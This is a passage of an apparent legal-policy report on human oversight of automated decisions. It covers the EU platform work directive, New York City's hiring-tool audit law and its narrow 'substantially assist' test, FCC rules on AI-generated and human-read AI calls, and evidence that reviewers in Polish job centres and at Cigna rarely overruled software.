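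The Directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems and evaluate the effects of individual decisions. These reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override the software, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. This goes further than the guidelines on Article 22, which do not protect reviewers from being punished for overruling the software.

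But the Directive gives this protection to the people who oversee and evaluate the systems. A separate paragraph requires a human being to make any decision to close an account, and the Directive does not clearly extend the protection to that person. One employee may do both jobs, and a court could reasonably read the two paragraphs together. A platform could also separate the jobs, with a small, well-protected oversight team at headquarters and a contractor elsewhere who confirms closures against a daily target. National lawmakers, most of whom have yet to pass their laws, could prevent this by extending the protection to everyone who decides on an account.

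The oversight team might expose such an arrangement. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how decisions made or supported by software affect workers. Workers' representatives are involved in the evaluation and receive information about the results. If the contractor had confirmed 9,990 of the last 10,000 closures, the representatives would have good reason to ask how long he spent on each. However, the Directive doesn't expressly require the platform to count how many closures he confirms.

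## New York City's hiring-tool law and its "substantially assist or replace" test, 2021–2026

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, can apply to hiring software even when a person makes the decision. It covers software that "substantially" assists a recruiter as well as software that replaces one, so an employer can't escape the law merely by showing that a recruiter took part. Coverage depends on how much the software contributed. In 2023 the city agency that enforces the law defined "substantially" narrowly, and few employers have published the required audits.

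The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) defines an "automated employment decision tool" as a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process must produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer must use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening applicants for a job or employees for promotion. Because the definition includes screening, the law can cover software that only helps choose whom to interview.

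An employer that uses such a tool has three main duties:

- It must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it.
- It must publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date on which it began using the tool.
- At least ten business days beforehand, it must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

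The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. Dividing the selection rate for Black applicants by the rate for White applicants gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool, as long as doing so breaks no other discrimination law. An applicant may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

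### What the 2023 rules count as substantial help

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote its rules. Under the final version, adopted in April 2023, an employer uses software "to substantially assist or replace" a decision only if it does one of three things:

1. It relies on the output alone and considers no other factors.
2. It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
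3. It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

In the department's first draft, from September 2022, the third situation covered using the output to "overrule or modify" such conclusions. The department dropped "or modify" that December, saying only that it wanted a focused definition. The deletion matters if, for example, a recruiter plans to interview an applicant, sees a low score and moves her to a reserve list. The score has modified his conclusion, but he could say the score did not overrule it.

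The rules handle arrangement E better than Article 22 of the GDPR does. If a recruiter clicks to confirm a "reject" mark and looks at nothing else, the employer is relying on the output alone, so the law applies despite the click. But the employer can avoid that result by saying that the recruiter also read the résumé.

Under the rules, the law also covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chose what the tool looks at and how much each item counts. If a recruiter picked the keywords and set their weights by hand, the filter is outside the law, even if it rejects nine in ten applicants before anyone reads their applications. The Italian delivery company Foodinho lost with a similar argument under the GDPR, but that argument would probably have worked in New York.

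### A recruiter who considers the score

Suppose a company advertises for a financial analyst and gets 400 applications. Software gives each applicant a score of up to 30 points. A recruiter then reads every application and awards up to 35 points for experience and up to 35 for the cover letter. The company adds up the points and interviews the top 20. But the recruiter is in a hurry and gives nearly everyone between 25 and 28 points on each of her two criteria.

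| Criterion | Maximum points | Points applicants usually get | Largest usual gap between two applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (recruiter) | 35 | 25–28 | 3 |
| Cover letter (recruiter) | 35 | 25–28 | 3 |
| Software score | 30 | 5–30 | 25 |

The recruiter's ratings can usually separate two applicants by at most six points. Anyone further behind than that on the software's score stays behind, so the shortlist will be close to the software's top 20.

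The company can truthfully say that its recruiter does not rely on the score alone, and on paper the score has the lowest weight of the three criteria. It does not overrule any conclusion, because she never reaches one of her own about whom to interview. On that reading, the company does not need an audit and does not have to notify the applicants.

An applicant could answer that a criterion's real weight is how much it affects the outcome, which would make the score by far the heaviest criterion. The rules do not specify which meaning of "weighted" applies. The applicant would need the company's scoring sheets to make this argument.

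The company would have a weaker case if the recruiter opened applications in order of score and stopped once she had 20 people to interview. If she stopped after reading 35, the score alone would have eliminated the other 365, which looks like the first situation in the rules. The company might still argue that the score only set her reading order.

### Objections to the narrow test

Civil rights groups predicted most of these problems. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022), a comment on the first draft, pointed out that under the weighting test, a tool that counts for 40 percent of a decision is not covered if another factor counts for as much, while a tool that counts for 15 percent is covered if every other factor counts for less. An employer could also give several tools equal weight, so that none outweighs the rest. The New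 York Civil Liberties Union called this "the most absurd case" in a comment that appears in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022).

When the department deleted "or modify", the center wrote again. Its *Revised Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2023) warned of "a loophole that could swallow the law", because employers could describe a tool's outputs as recommendations that people then "either rubber-stamp or hesitate to contradict". Read literally, the rules cover pure rubber-stamping, because the employer relies on the output alone. They are harder to apply to a hesitant recruiter who likes a résumé, sees "not recommended" beside it and rejects the candidate. Even she may not know whether the recommendation overruled her conclusion or helped her form it.

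The center asked the department either to leave "substantially assist" with its ordinary meaning or to cover any tool whose output is "an important or significant factor" in the decision. The department adopted neither proposal, though the second would probably have covered the company with the hurried recruiter.

Data & Society, a research institute, made a broader objection in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It said that most tools on the market sort and score applicants while people still make the final decisions, so the rules would probably leave most scored job seekers unprotected. The final rules partly meet this objection by requiring an audit of a tool that screens résumés early on, even if a person later decides whom to hire. But the employer can still dispute how much the score counted at the screening stage.

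### The employers' case

Employers and their lawyers wanted a definition they could apply. Seyfarth (2022), a law firm that represents employers, told the department that companies comply better when they know for certain which tools the law covers. This is a good argument for defining "substantially" but a weaker one for the weighting test, which is clear only if a company chooses people by formula. A recruiter who reads a résumé with a score beside it usually couldn't say how much weight she gave each.

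Other comments proposed narrowing the technical half of the definition. Mike Fetzer, who wrote to the department several times, suggested removing "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" because those terms could cover many tools that nobody would ordinarily call AI.

Companies also argued that the software has benefits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Feedback letter to NYC DCWP* (2023) said employers use AI to avoid their own unconscious bias. HireVue, which sells video interviewing and assessment software, made a similar point about human recruiters and objected to a "one size fits all" law. They may be right about some tools, but an audit could show that, so their argument supports using the software more than exempting it from audits.

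The law placed real practical burdens on some employers. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in one year, or about 29 for each. It feared that giving ten days' notice would delay urgent hiring of nurses. The city largely dealt with this by letting employers post one standing notice on their websites, so they did not have to wait ten days for each new vacancy.

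The narrow test also gives companies a reason to rely less on the software, as the SCHUFA judgment does for lenders, though the employers did not stress this.

### Searching for audits at 391 employers

The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices as a job seeker might. The researchers started with employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, added some large internship providers and others, removed those far from the city, and drew a random sample of 391. After an hour of training, students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and e-mailed employers to ask what the students had missed.

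They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit, or about 5 percent. Other early counts were also low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. The Cybersecurity Law Report ran its own searches and took tips from lawyers and auditors, and its article *NYC AI Audit Law* reports finding audit results from five companies.

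The students found no audit on the websites of 95 percent of employers, but the study does not show how many of those employers broke the law. An employer might use no hiring software, or might have judged that the law does not cover the software it uses. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or paid for one and decided to keep the results private. Some of these are violations and others are not, and Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell which applies.

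The missing notices are even weaker evidence, because the law lets employers send them by e-mail or post, and the students would not have received those because they did not apply for any jobs. The sample also overrepresented professional jobs, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

Twenty-six employers answered the researchers' e-mails, and 23 of them said Local Law 144 did not apply to them. One of the others said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. Some employers stated on their websites that they did not rely solely on software when hiring. That would be a good answer under Article 22, but it is not enough under Local Law 144, which also covers a score that outweighs everything else. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

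*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them. This overstates their legal discretion, because the city is not bound by an employer's opinion and can investigate and seek a fine, but in practice that opinion stands unless somebody checks it.

### The Comptroller's audit

Hardly anybody complained during the law's first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff had made test complaints about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits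 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, drawn from lists by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data they used and how companies posted the results. The department had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

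Mayuga (2025), who then ran the department, had been fairly candid about the reasons that June in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*. She told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and was taking an "education-first approach". She also said it had received few complaints. Applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, so they are less likely to complain if the employer skips it. Most of the Comptroller's test calls would not have appeared in the department's complaint count either.

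The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully, check that companies renew them each year, and sometimes interview employers or ask for a demonstration of their software. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a way to find violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the 17. It saw no evidence of widespread violations and said its limited resources meant it would rely mainly on complaints.

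Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it allows proactive enforcement. The law's wording supports the Comptroller's reading, at least on whether the city must wait for a complaint. It lets the city's lawyers bring any action that is "appropriate or necessary" to correct a violation, and does not mention complaints.

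The department has since gained a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, and the mayor has given him more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine's strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 report on a council hearing. WilmerHale advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. Council member Julie Won has also proposed an office for AI oversight inside the department, which supporters say would address gaps in enforcing the hiring law (Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms*, 2026).

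These steps concern enforcement. The definition had not changed by January 2026, when DLA Piper presented the original wording and the three-part test as current law.

### A weak definition or weak enforcement

Employers may publish few audits because the law's definition exempts them or because nobody enforces the law. The main evidence against the definition is that 23 employers told researchers the law did not apply to them. But this group is small and self-selected, and their answer alone doesn't show why they thought so. They may have used no hiring software, given its score a low weight, or been wrong about the law. A company that expects no inspection has little reason to check whether the law applies to it.

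The Comptroller's 17 possible violations suggest a problem with enforcement. The law's definition can hardly explain them, because nearly all of the companies had presumably accepted that the law covered them when they published their audits. But the finding is not evidence about the far larger number of companies that published no audit.

Some employers may also publish no audit because they fear being sued. In interviews that Wright and colleagues cite, auditors said clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market do worse. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began.

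Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A company with a bad bias audit result might prefer to risk that fine rather than publish evidence for a discrimination suit like Mobley v. Workday. A real prospect of fines might persuade such a company to publish, but a wider definition would not, because the company already knows that the law covers it.

A study could separate these explanations by sampling employers that have published nothing, asking what software they use, and watching how recruiters use the output. It would show how many employers have no tool, how many have one that falls outside the three situations, and how many are breaking the law. The department is better placed to do this than any researcher, but it told the Comptroller that it would not go looking for violations. The failures of enforcement are well documented, but the effect of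 the definition is still mostly inferred from its wording.

The definition also makes the law harder to enforce. To prove that the company with the hurried recruiter broke it, an investigator would have to get the company's scoring sheets, work out how much each criterion mattered, and persuade a tribunal that "weighted" refers to the weight a criterion carries in practice.

Wright and colleagues propose defining the tools by their purpose, so that the law would cover any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Companies whose recruiters give the score little weight would then have to pay for audits too, and could fairly object. But an investigator would need to establish only that the software scores applicants, which the vendor may well advertise. California and Colorado have since tried other wordings.

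## AI voices and people who read AI scripts, 2024–2026

The TCPA, a US law, has restricted calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" since 1991. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that this existing wording covers AI-generated voices because they are artificial. A company therefore needs consent before it calls a mobile phone with an AI voice, even if an employee monitors the conversation. If an employee instead reads the AI's words aloud, the voice is human and this rule does not seem to apply.

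### A voice that no person is speaking

The FCC began asking how AI might affect unwanted calls in November 2023. Two months later, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's, urging them to skip the state's primary and "save" their votes for the general election. The FCC issued its ruling within weeks, and in May it proposed fining Steve Kramer $6 million over the calls.

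The TCPA does not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice". In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that cloned and similar voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". It also concluded that a voice is prerecorded if an AI system builds its side of the call from recordings of a real person. No commenter opposed either conclusion.

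A company using such a voice needs prior consent from the person it calls, and that consent must be in writing for sales calls. The company must identify itself at the start of the message, and a sales message must also include a way to opt out.

The FCC rejected an argument that companies might make, that a good AI agent deserves the same treatment as a live one because it is as responsive. It said the Act has no exception for "technologies that purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent". It also rejected the argument that a person is on the call too, citing its 2020 soundboard ruling that a call uses a prerecorded voice even when a live agent picks the clips.

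The ruling does not mention arrangement C, but the company has little basis to argue that the ruling doesn't apply, because its employee controls even less of the call than a soundboard operator does. If she breaks in after a minute, the AI voice has already started the call.

Arrangement D is different because the debt collector is speaking. A law firm's summary on JD Supra concludes that the test under the ruling is whether a real person is talking in real time. Squire Patton Boggs (2024), another law firm, pointed out that the FCC had not required consent for using AI to create text. On this reasoning, a call in which the collector reads out only what the software writes is legally no different from one in which he chooses his own words.

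### The proposed definition of an AI-generated call

The FCC next wanted callers to disclose their use of AI, and for that it needed to define an AI call. In August 2024 it proposed rules in a notice with the same title as the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The proposed definition of an "AI-generated call" has four parts:

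- The call "uses any technology or tool to generate" one of two things, namely "an artificial or prerecorded voice or a text".
- The tool does this with "computational technology or other machine learning", which includes predictive algorithms and large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots.
- It does so to "process natural language and produce voice or text content".
- That content serves to communicate with the person called "over an outbound telephone call".

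The FCC seems to have used "a text" to mean a text message, since a footnote explains that the word "call" in the notice includes text messages. On that reading, the definition does not cover arrangement D, because the software puts words on the collector's screen, the collector reads them aloud, and nobody sends the borrower a text message.

A lawyer for the borrower could try a more literal reading. The software processes what the borrower says and produces text content, which the collector uses to communicate with her on an outbound call. The same footnote gives the aim as disclosure of "AI-generated content on calls", and a script might be such content. But the FCC also wanted to avoid burdening AI "that consumers never interact with", and the collector could say that the borrower is interacting with him, not with the software.

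Even if the borrower won that argument she would gain nothing, because the proposed duties are narrower than the definition:

1. When a company asks for consent to artificial or prerecorded calls, it must disclose that this may include AI-generated calls.
2. When it asks for consent to autodialed text messages, it must disclose that they may include AI-generated content.
3. When it uses an AI-generated voice, it must say so at the beginning of each call.

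None of these applies to a live voice reading AI-written words.

The disclosure duty for text messages would also do little, because it covers only messages sent with an autodialer. Since Duguid, hardly any system that texts people from a list counts as an autodialer. A company could text each customer a different sales pitch written by AI without disclosing anything.

The FCC asked the public whether its definition was "overinclusive or underinclusive". It also asked whether it needed a definition, since the statute already covers artificial voices.

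### Responses to the proposal

In *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers*, Saunders and Carter (2024) wrote for four consumer groups, including the National Consumer Law Center, that wanted new consent and disclosure duties to cover fewer calls than the FCC had proposed. The groups saw no need for these duties when an AI voice reads out the time of a medical appointment, because a person chose the words and the patient doesn't care who recorded them. They wanted the duties to apply when AI holds a conversation or imitates a particular person, business or government body.

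Much of Saunders and Carter's case for regulating AI conversations concerns the words rather than the voice. They warned that AI can make up plausible falsehoods, and that an AI debt collector trained on biased data might press people of colour harder for payment. A borrower in arrangement D faces both risks if the collector reads out whatever appears on the collector's screen. Yet they limited their request to calls that "include an AI-generated voice". They knew that people and software share this work, since they mention programs that adjust the tone of a collector's message and choose which collector gets the case.

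The limit may have been a sensible tactic, because these commenters were asking the FCC to use its powers under the TCPA, and the Act gives it no obvious power over who writes a live caller's lines. Other commenters also seem to have paid little attention to workers who read AI text.

Telephone companies and callers worried more about consent. NTCA, which represents rural telephone and broadband providers, warned that changing the consent rules could stop people from receiving calls they want. The American Association of Political Consultants, in AAPC (2024), said it "staunchly opposes" fraudulent and misleading robocalls and noted that it had denounced the fake Biden call. The FCC had anticipated the concern about consent. In the Federal Register (2024), it acknowledged that large companies already hold consents they rely on every day, and asked whether to let companies keep using them.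 It also asked whether requiring a second, separate consent might confuse people who thought they had refused AI calls and then received one.

The FCC appears not to have adopted the proposal. The September draft of its next major robocall order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), deals mainly with how people withdraw consent and with fraud alerts from banks. The final version took effect on 25 November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*.

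That order does affect the people AI voices call. A company making informational calls may now choose a single way for people to withdraw their consent, such as a website, as long as it discloses the choice clearly. Before, it had to honour a request made in any reasonable manner. A borrower who tells an AI voice to stop calling may therefore not have withdrawn her consent, even if the software correctly recognised her request.

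### McLaughlin v. McKesson

The 2024 ruling also has less force in court than it had when the FCC issued it. Many trial judges used to think they had to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA, because the Hobbs Act sends challenges to FCC orders directly to the appeals courts. In McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson, a case about unsolicited faxes, the trial court treated as binding a ruling by the FCC's consumer bureau that the TCPA does not cover faxes received through an online service. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that trial courts must interpret the TCPA for themselves and give the agency's view appropriate respect, but need not adopt it.

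This probably changes little for calls in which an AI voice does all the talking. "Artificial" is an ordinary word, and a computer-synthesised voice clearly fits it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, had already described an artificial voice in 2023 as including a human-sounding voice "originated by artificial intelligence", and the FCC cited that description.

Judges have more reason to disagree with the FCC where it went beyond the plain words of the Act. For example, the FCC treats "make" and "initiate" as the same thing, although the Act uses "make" for calls to mobile phones and "initiate" for calls to homes. The FCC also went beyond the plain words in deciding that a live agent's presence makes no difference, though the text supports that view fairly well. The change can also help the person called, because a judge may now read the Act more broadly than the FCC did.

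### Calls that begin with a live voice

Suppose a worker at a home insulation company calls a mobile phone and says, "Hello, is that Mrs Jones? I'll put you through to my colleague." The colleague is an AI voice, which talks for the next ten minutes. Whether the company needed consent depends on whether the Act covers every voice in a call or only the first.

Two rulings that looked at how a call began give the company an argument. In Howard v. Republican National Committee (January 2026), the Ninth Circuit considered a call that began as a text message with no voice and included a video that the voter had to click to play. An Illinois ruling concerned a recording that a caller played during a live call.

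No court appears to have applied this reasoning to a handover to an AI voice, so what follows is analysis. If only the opening counts, the company made its call with a live voice and needed no consent under this rule. The worker's greeting takes perhaps fifteen seconds. Leaving aside the time spent waiting for people to answer, she could open 240 calls an hour, and the AI could handle the rest of each one. She would be doing roughly what the clicker agent did in Collins, supplying a brief human act at the step that determines whether the rule applies.

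Mrs Jones can answer that in Howard the recipient started the recording, whereas here the company starts the AI voice. The Act also restricts calls "using" an artificial voice, and in ordinary English a call uses a voice that does nearly all the talking, even if it joins partway through. Her reading seems the better one, at least if the company planned the handover before it dialled.

Both sides can cite the FCC's ruling. In one paragraph, the FCC required consent before a call that "utilizes" an AI-generated voice, which would include this call. In another, it referred to calls "initiated using" such a voice, which might exclude it.

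A test that looks only at how a call opens appeals to judges because it doesn't require consent when a worker ends a live conversation with a recording of the contract terms. But the result depends heavily on the order of events. If an AI voice says hello and a worker takes over after fifteen seconds, the company needs consent even though the worker handles almost all of the conversation.

The worker could also ask Mrs Jones whether she minds talking to an AI assistant. If she agrees, the handover is honest, but the Act requires consent before the call, and for a sales call it must be in writing. The company could instead text her an invitation to ring a number that an AI voice answers. The FCC accepts that the Act does not cover technology for answering incoming calls, so the company would need no consent for the voice, though it would still have to consider the rules on text messages.

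### Software that changes a worker's accent

Companies such as Sanas sell software that changes a call-centre worker's accent as she speaks. She chooses and speaks her own words, but the software alters the voice the customer hears. Whether that makes the voice "artificial" under the TCPA seems to be an open question.

The FCC's reason for covering cloned voices suggests that calls in which a person reads an AI script should not be covered, since a person is speaking. But the soundboard ruling shows that a live person's control over a call isn't enough to exempt it. The FCC's treatment of disability also suggests that the worker's role may not determine whether a call is covered. Its 2024 proposal would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use technology to speak on the telephone. Saunders and Carter supported protecting them and asked the FCC to exclude such voices from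 the meaning of "artificial voice".

The exemption and the exclusion would have been unnecessary if a voice controlled by a person were never artificial. Someone who speaks by typing into a speech device chooses every word, and the FCC still thought she might need an exemption. The worker whose accent is changed has a stronger case that her voice isn't artificial, because the software alters her own speech. A judge would probably hesitate to hold that a modest adjustment turns a live conversation into a robocall. That hesitation would be less likely if the software replaced her voice with a celebrity's.

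Carr (2026) said in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that the FCC was seeking comment on requiring call-centre workers to be "proficient in American Standard English". The statement concerns workers, not software. If the FCC adopts such a rule and proficiency includes accent, companies would have another reason to buy these programs, and someone would have to decide whether a program's output counts as the worker's proficiency.

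The voice rule does not depend on who chose the words, as a comparison of these calls shows:

| Call | Who chooses the words | What the customer hears | Does the voice rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played recordings (arrangement B) | Worker | Recorded clips | Yes, according to the FCC |
| Monitored AI voice (arrangement C) | Software | AI voice | Almost certainly |
| Person reading an AI script (arrangement D) | Software | Worker's own voice | Probably not |
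| Live greeting, then AI voice | Worker, then software | Worker's voice, then AI voice | Undecided |
| Live worker with a changed accent | Worker | Worker's voice, altered by software | Undecided |

### The echoborg experiments

People who hear another person speak may not suspect that a program is choosing the words. Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, then at the London School of Economics, tested this in *A Truly Human Interface* (2015) with people they called echoborgs, who repeated a chatbot's words aloud in real time. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had earlier used the technique with one person repeating another's words.

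Corti and Gillespie ran three experiments, each comparing people who talked to an echoborg face to face with people who dealt with a chatbot through text:

1. In a Turing test, participants had to tell a chatbot from a human being. Giving the chatbot a human speaker did not improve its chance of passing, but participants rated it as more human-like.
2. Participants had to decide whether a chatbot was really producing the other party's words or the other party was only pretending to be a chatbot. Those who met an echoborg were more likely to think it was pretending.
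3. Participants did not know that a chatbot was involved. The vast majority of those who talked to an echoborg did not sense that they were dealing with a machine, unlike those who used text.

The third experiment most resembles arrangement D, because a borrower who picks up the phone has no reason to suspect a program. Saunders and Carter wanted disclosure partly because an AI voice may confuse people about whether they are speaking to a human. The experiment suggests that a human voice can hide the program even better, yet neither the voice rule nor the proposed disclosure would cover that call.

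The experiments are imperfect evidence about telephone calls. The participants could see the echoborg's face and body, which may have persuaded them more than the voice did. An echoborg also repeats everything, whereas a debt collector can skip a line that he thinks is false or cruel. The chatbots of 2015 were clumsy, so most people today would find it harder to recognise a program even through text. That would narrow the gap between the two groups, but listeners in arrangement D would probably be no more suspicious.

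The first experiment offers some support for disclosure. Participants knew they might be dealing with a program, and having a person speak the chatbot's words did not prevent its detection. A borrower who hears at the start that software is writing the collector's replies might likewise listen more critically. She probably couldn't recognize a current model from its words alone, so she would depend on the collector to tell her.

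There is still a case for leaving arrangement D out of the TCPA. A collector who reads aloud can talk to only one borrower at a time, which limits the number of calls, and debt collection law prohibits false statements whether or not software wrote them. But the borrower has no way of knowing that the person she is trying to persuade may not be deciding what to say.

### Political calls and the Club for Growth petition

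On 31 August 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let callers use artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI-generated ones, for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) set deadlines of 5 October for public comments and 19 October for replies, the latter about two weeks before the midterm elections.

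The group asked for an exemption. It did not argue that an AI voice falls outside the definition, as soundboard companies had argued about their clips. The FCC can exempt calls to mobile phones if they are free to the recipient, and it has exempted messages about package deliveries and bank fraud. An exemption would also be less vulnerable under McLaughlin than an interpretation, because Congress expressly gave the FCC the power to grant exemptions.

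According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), Club for Growth's petition proposes the conditions that already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines. A caller could ring the same line no more than three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list. Because the limit applies to each caller separately, a voter in a contested district could get 60 calls in a month from twenty campaigns and committees. Since 2019 Congress has required any exemption to specify who may make the calls, but the petition asks for one that covers callers generally.

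ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives arguments on both sides. Club for Growth said AI calls would help political groups reach more voters, in more languages, and make polls more accurate. Its president, David McIntosh, argued that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as much as a delivery update. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought granting the request would weaken a major deterrent, even though some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply.

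McIntosh has a point about consistency, since it is a little odd that a courier may use a recorded voice without consent and a candidate may not. But the constitutional argument is weaker than it sounds. When the political consultants' association, whose members wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones, brought a challenge, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that an exemption for collecting government debts was invalid because it favoured one kind of speech. It left the restriction on political calls in place. An exemption for political calls might invite the same objection from charities or businesses.

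Consumer and privacy groups opposed the petition. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) warned in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that approval could spread deepfakes of recognisable voices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the FCC to deny the petition in full, and argued that unwanted political calls to mobile phones are at least as disruptive as other unwanted calls.

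The FCC's notice also covered a petition from Joe Shields, who asked the agency to rule that a texting system is an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being" only to click "send" on thousands of messages an hour. He may well be right that such a person adds nothing, but since Duguid he would also need to show that the system can use a random or sequential number generator.

Club for Growth's petition was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index. On 30 October, four days before the election, EPIC was still urging the FCC to deny it. The FCC does not appear to have ruled on either petition since.

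## What studies show about people who review software's decisions

Laws that exempt a decision because a person reviewed it rest on the assumption that review changes some results. In arrangement E, the bank employee would occasionally approve a loan marked "decline". In Polish job centres and at a large American health insurer, reviewers seem to have overruled the software very rarely. Experiments also suggest that people who do overrule software often do so when it is right.

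### Job centres in Poland

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people by their "employment potential". A clerk interviewed each person and picked the answers from fixed lists, with 22 choices for the main obstacle to returning to work. The software turned the answers into a score and put the person in one of three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2 percent of people were placed in the first category, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software shut many people out of employment programmes.

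Clerks could change the category, but they reportedly did so for fewer than one person in a hundred. HIIG notes that the rules made changes difficult. Unemployed people also had no right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, recommended creating one after gathering statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewing officials and unemployed people.

The figure probably understates the clerks' influence a little. They also entered the answers, so a clerk who read a hesitant reply generously could affect the category without changing it afterwards. It is hard to say how many categories were wrong, because a person's category affected the help she got, and so perhaps her chance of finding work. A long spell of unemployment afterwards therefore doesn't show that the program had judged her correctly.

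### Cigna's doctors

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two American news organisations, reported how the insurer Cigna rejected certain medical claims. A program called PxDx checked the treatment against a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the treatment was on the list, Cigna paid automatically. If it was not, one of Cigna's doctors could reject the claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

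Company documents showed that the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected about 60,000 in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed. Because the doctors could reject claims in bulk, the average is probably the time they took to sign off on a batch divided by the number of claims in it, and they may not have looked at most of the claims.

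Cigna replied that the system paid doctors and hospitals quickly and freed its own doctors for more complex cases. It also said a rejection should not cost patients anything extra if they had used providers in its network. In an interview carried by OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, the reporter Maya Miller accepted that the system approved some claims automatically, but said the story was about the ones it rejected.

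Cigna's reply is a good defence of automatic approvals, since few patients would want a doctor to spend time confirming that Cigna should pay. But it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature added to a rejection. If the list was medically sound and a mismatch was enough to justify a rejection, then the list determined the outcome, and Cigna could have said so. The Hospitalist reports that two members have sued in California, where state rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims.

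Cigna's doctors were also short of time when they did open files. A later ProPublica article, republished by the campaign group PNHP, describes internal dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive procedure in advance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the job well in that time.

The documents show how quickly Cigna's doctors rejected claims, but not how many of the rejections were mistakes. The Polish evidence doesn't show how many mistakes were made either.

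### Experiments in hiring and lending

In an experiment, researchers can control the software's advice and see how much it changes people's decisions. Psychologists have long found that people trust such advice too much, a tendency they call automation bias.

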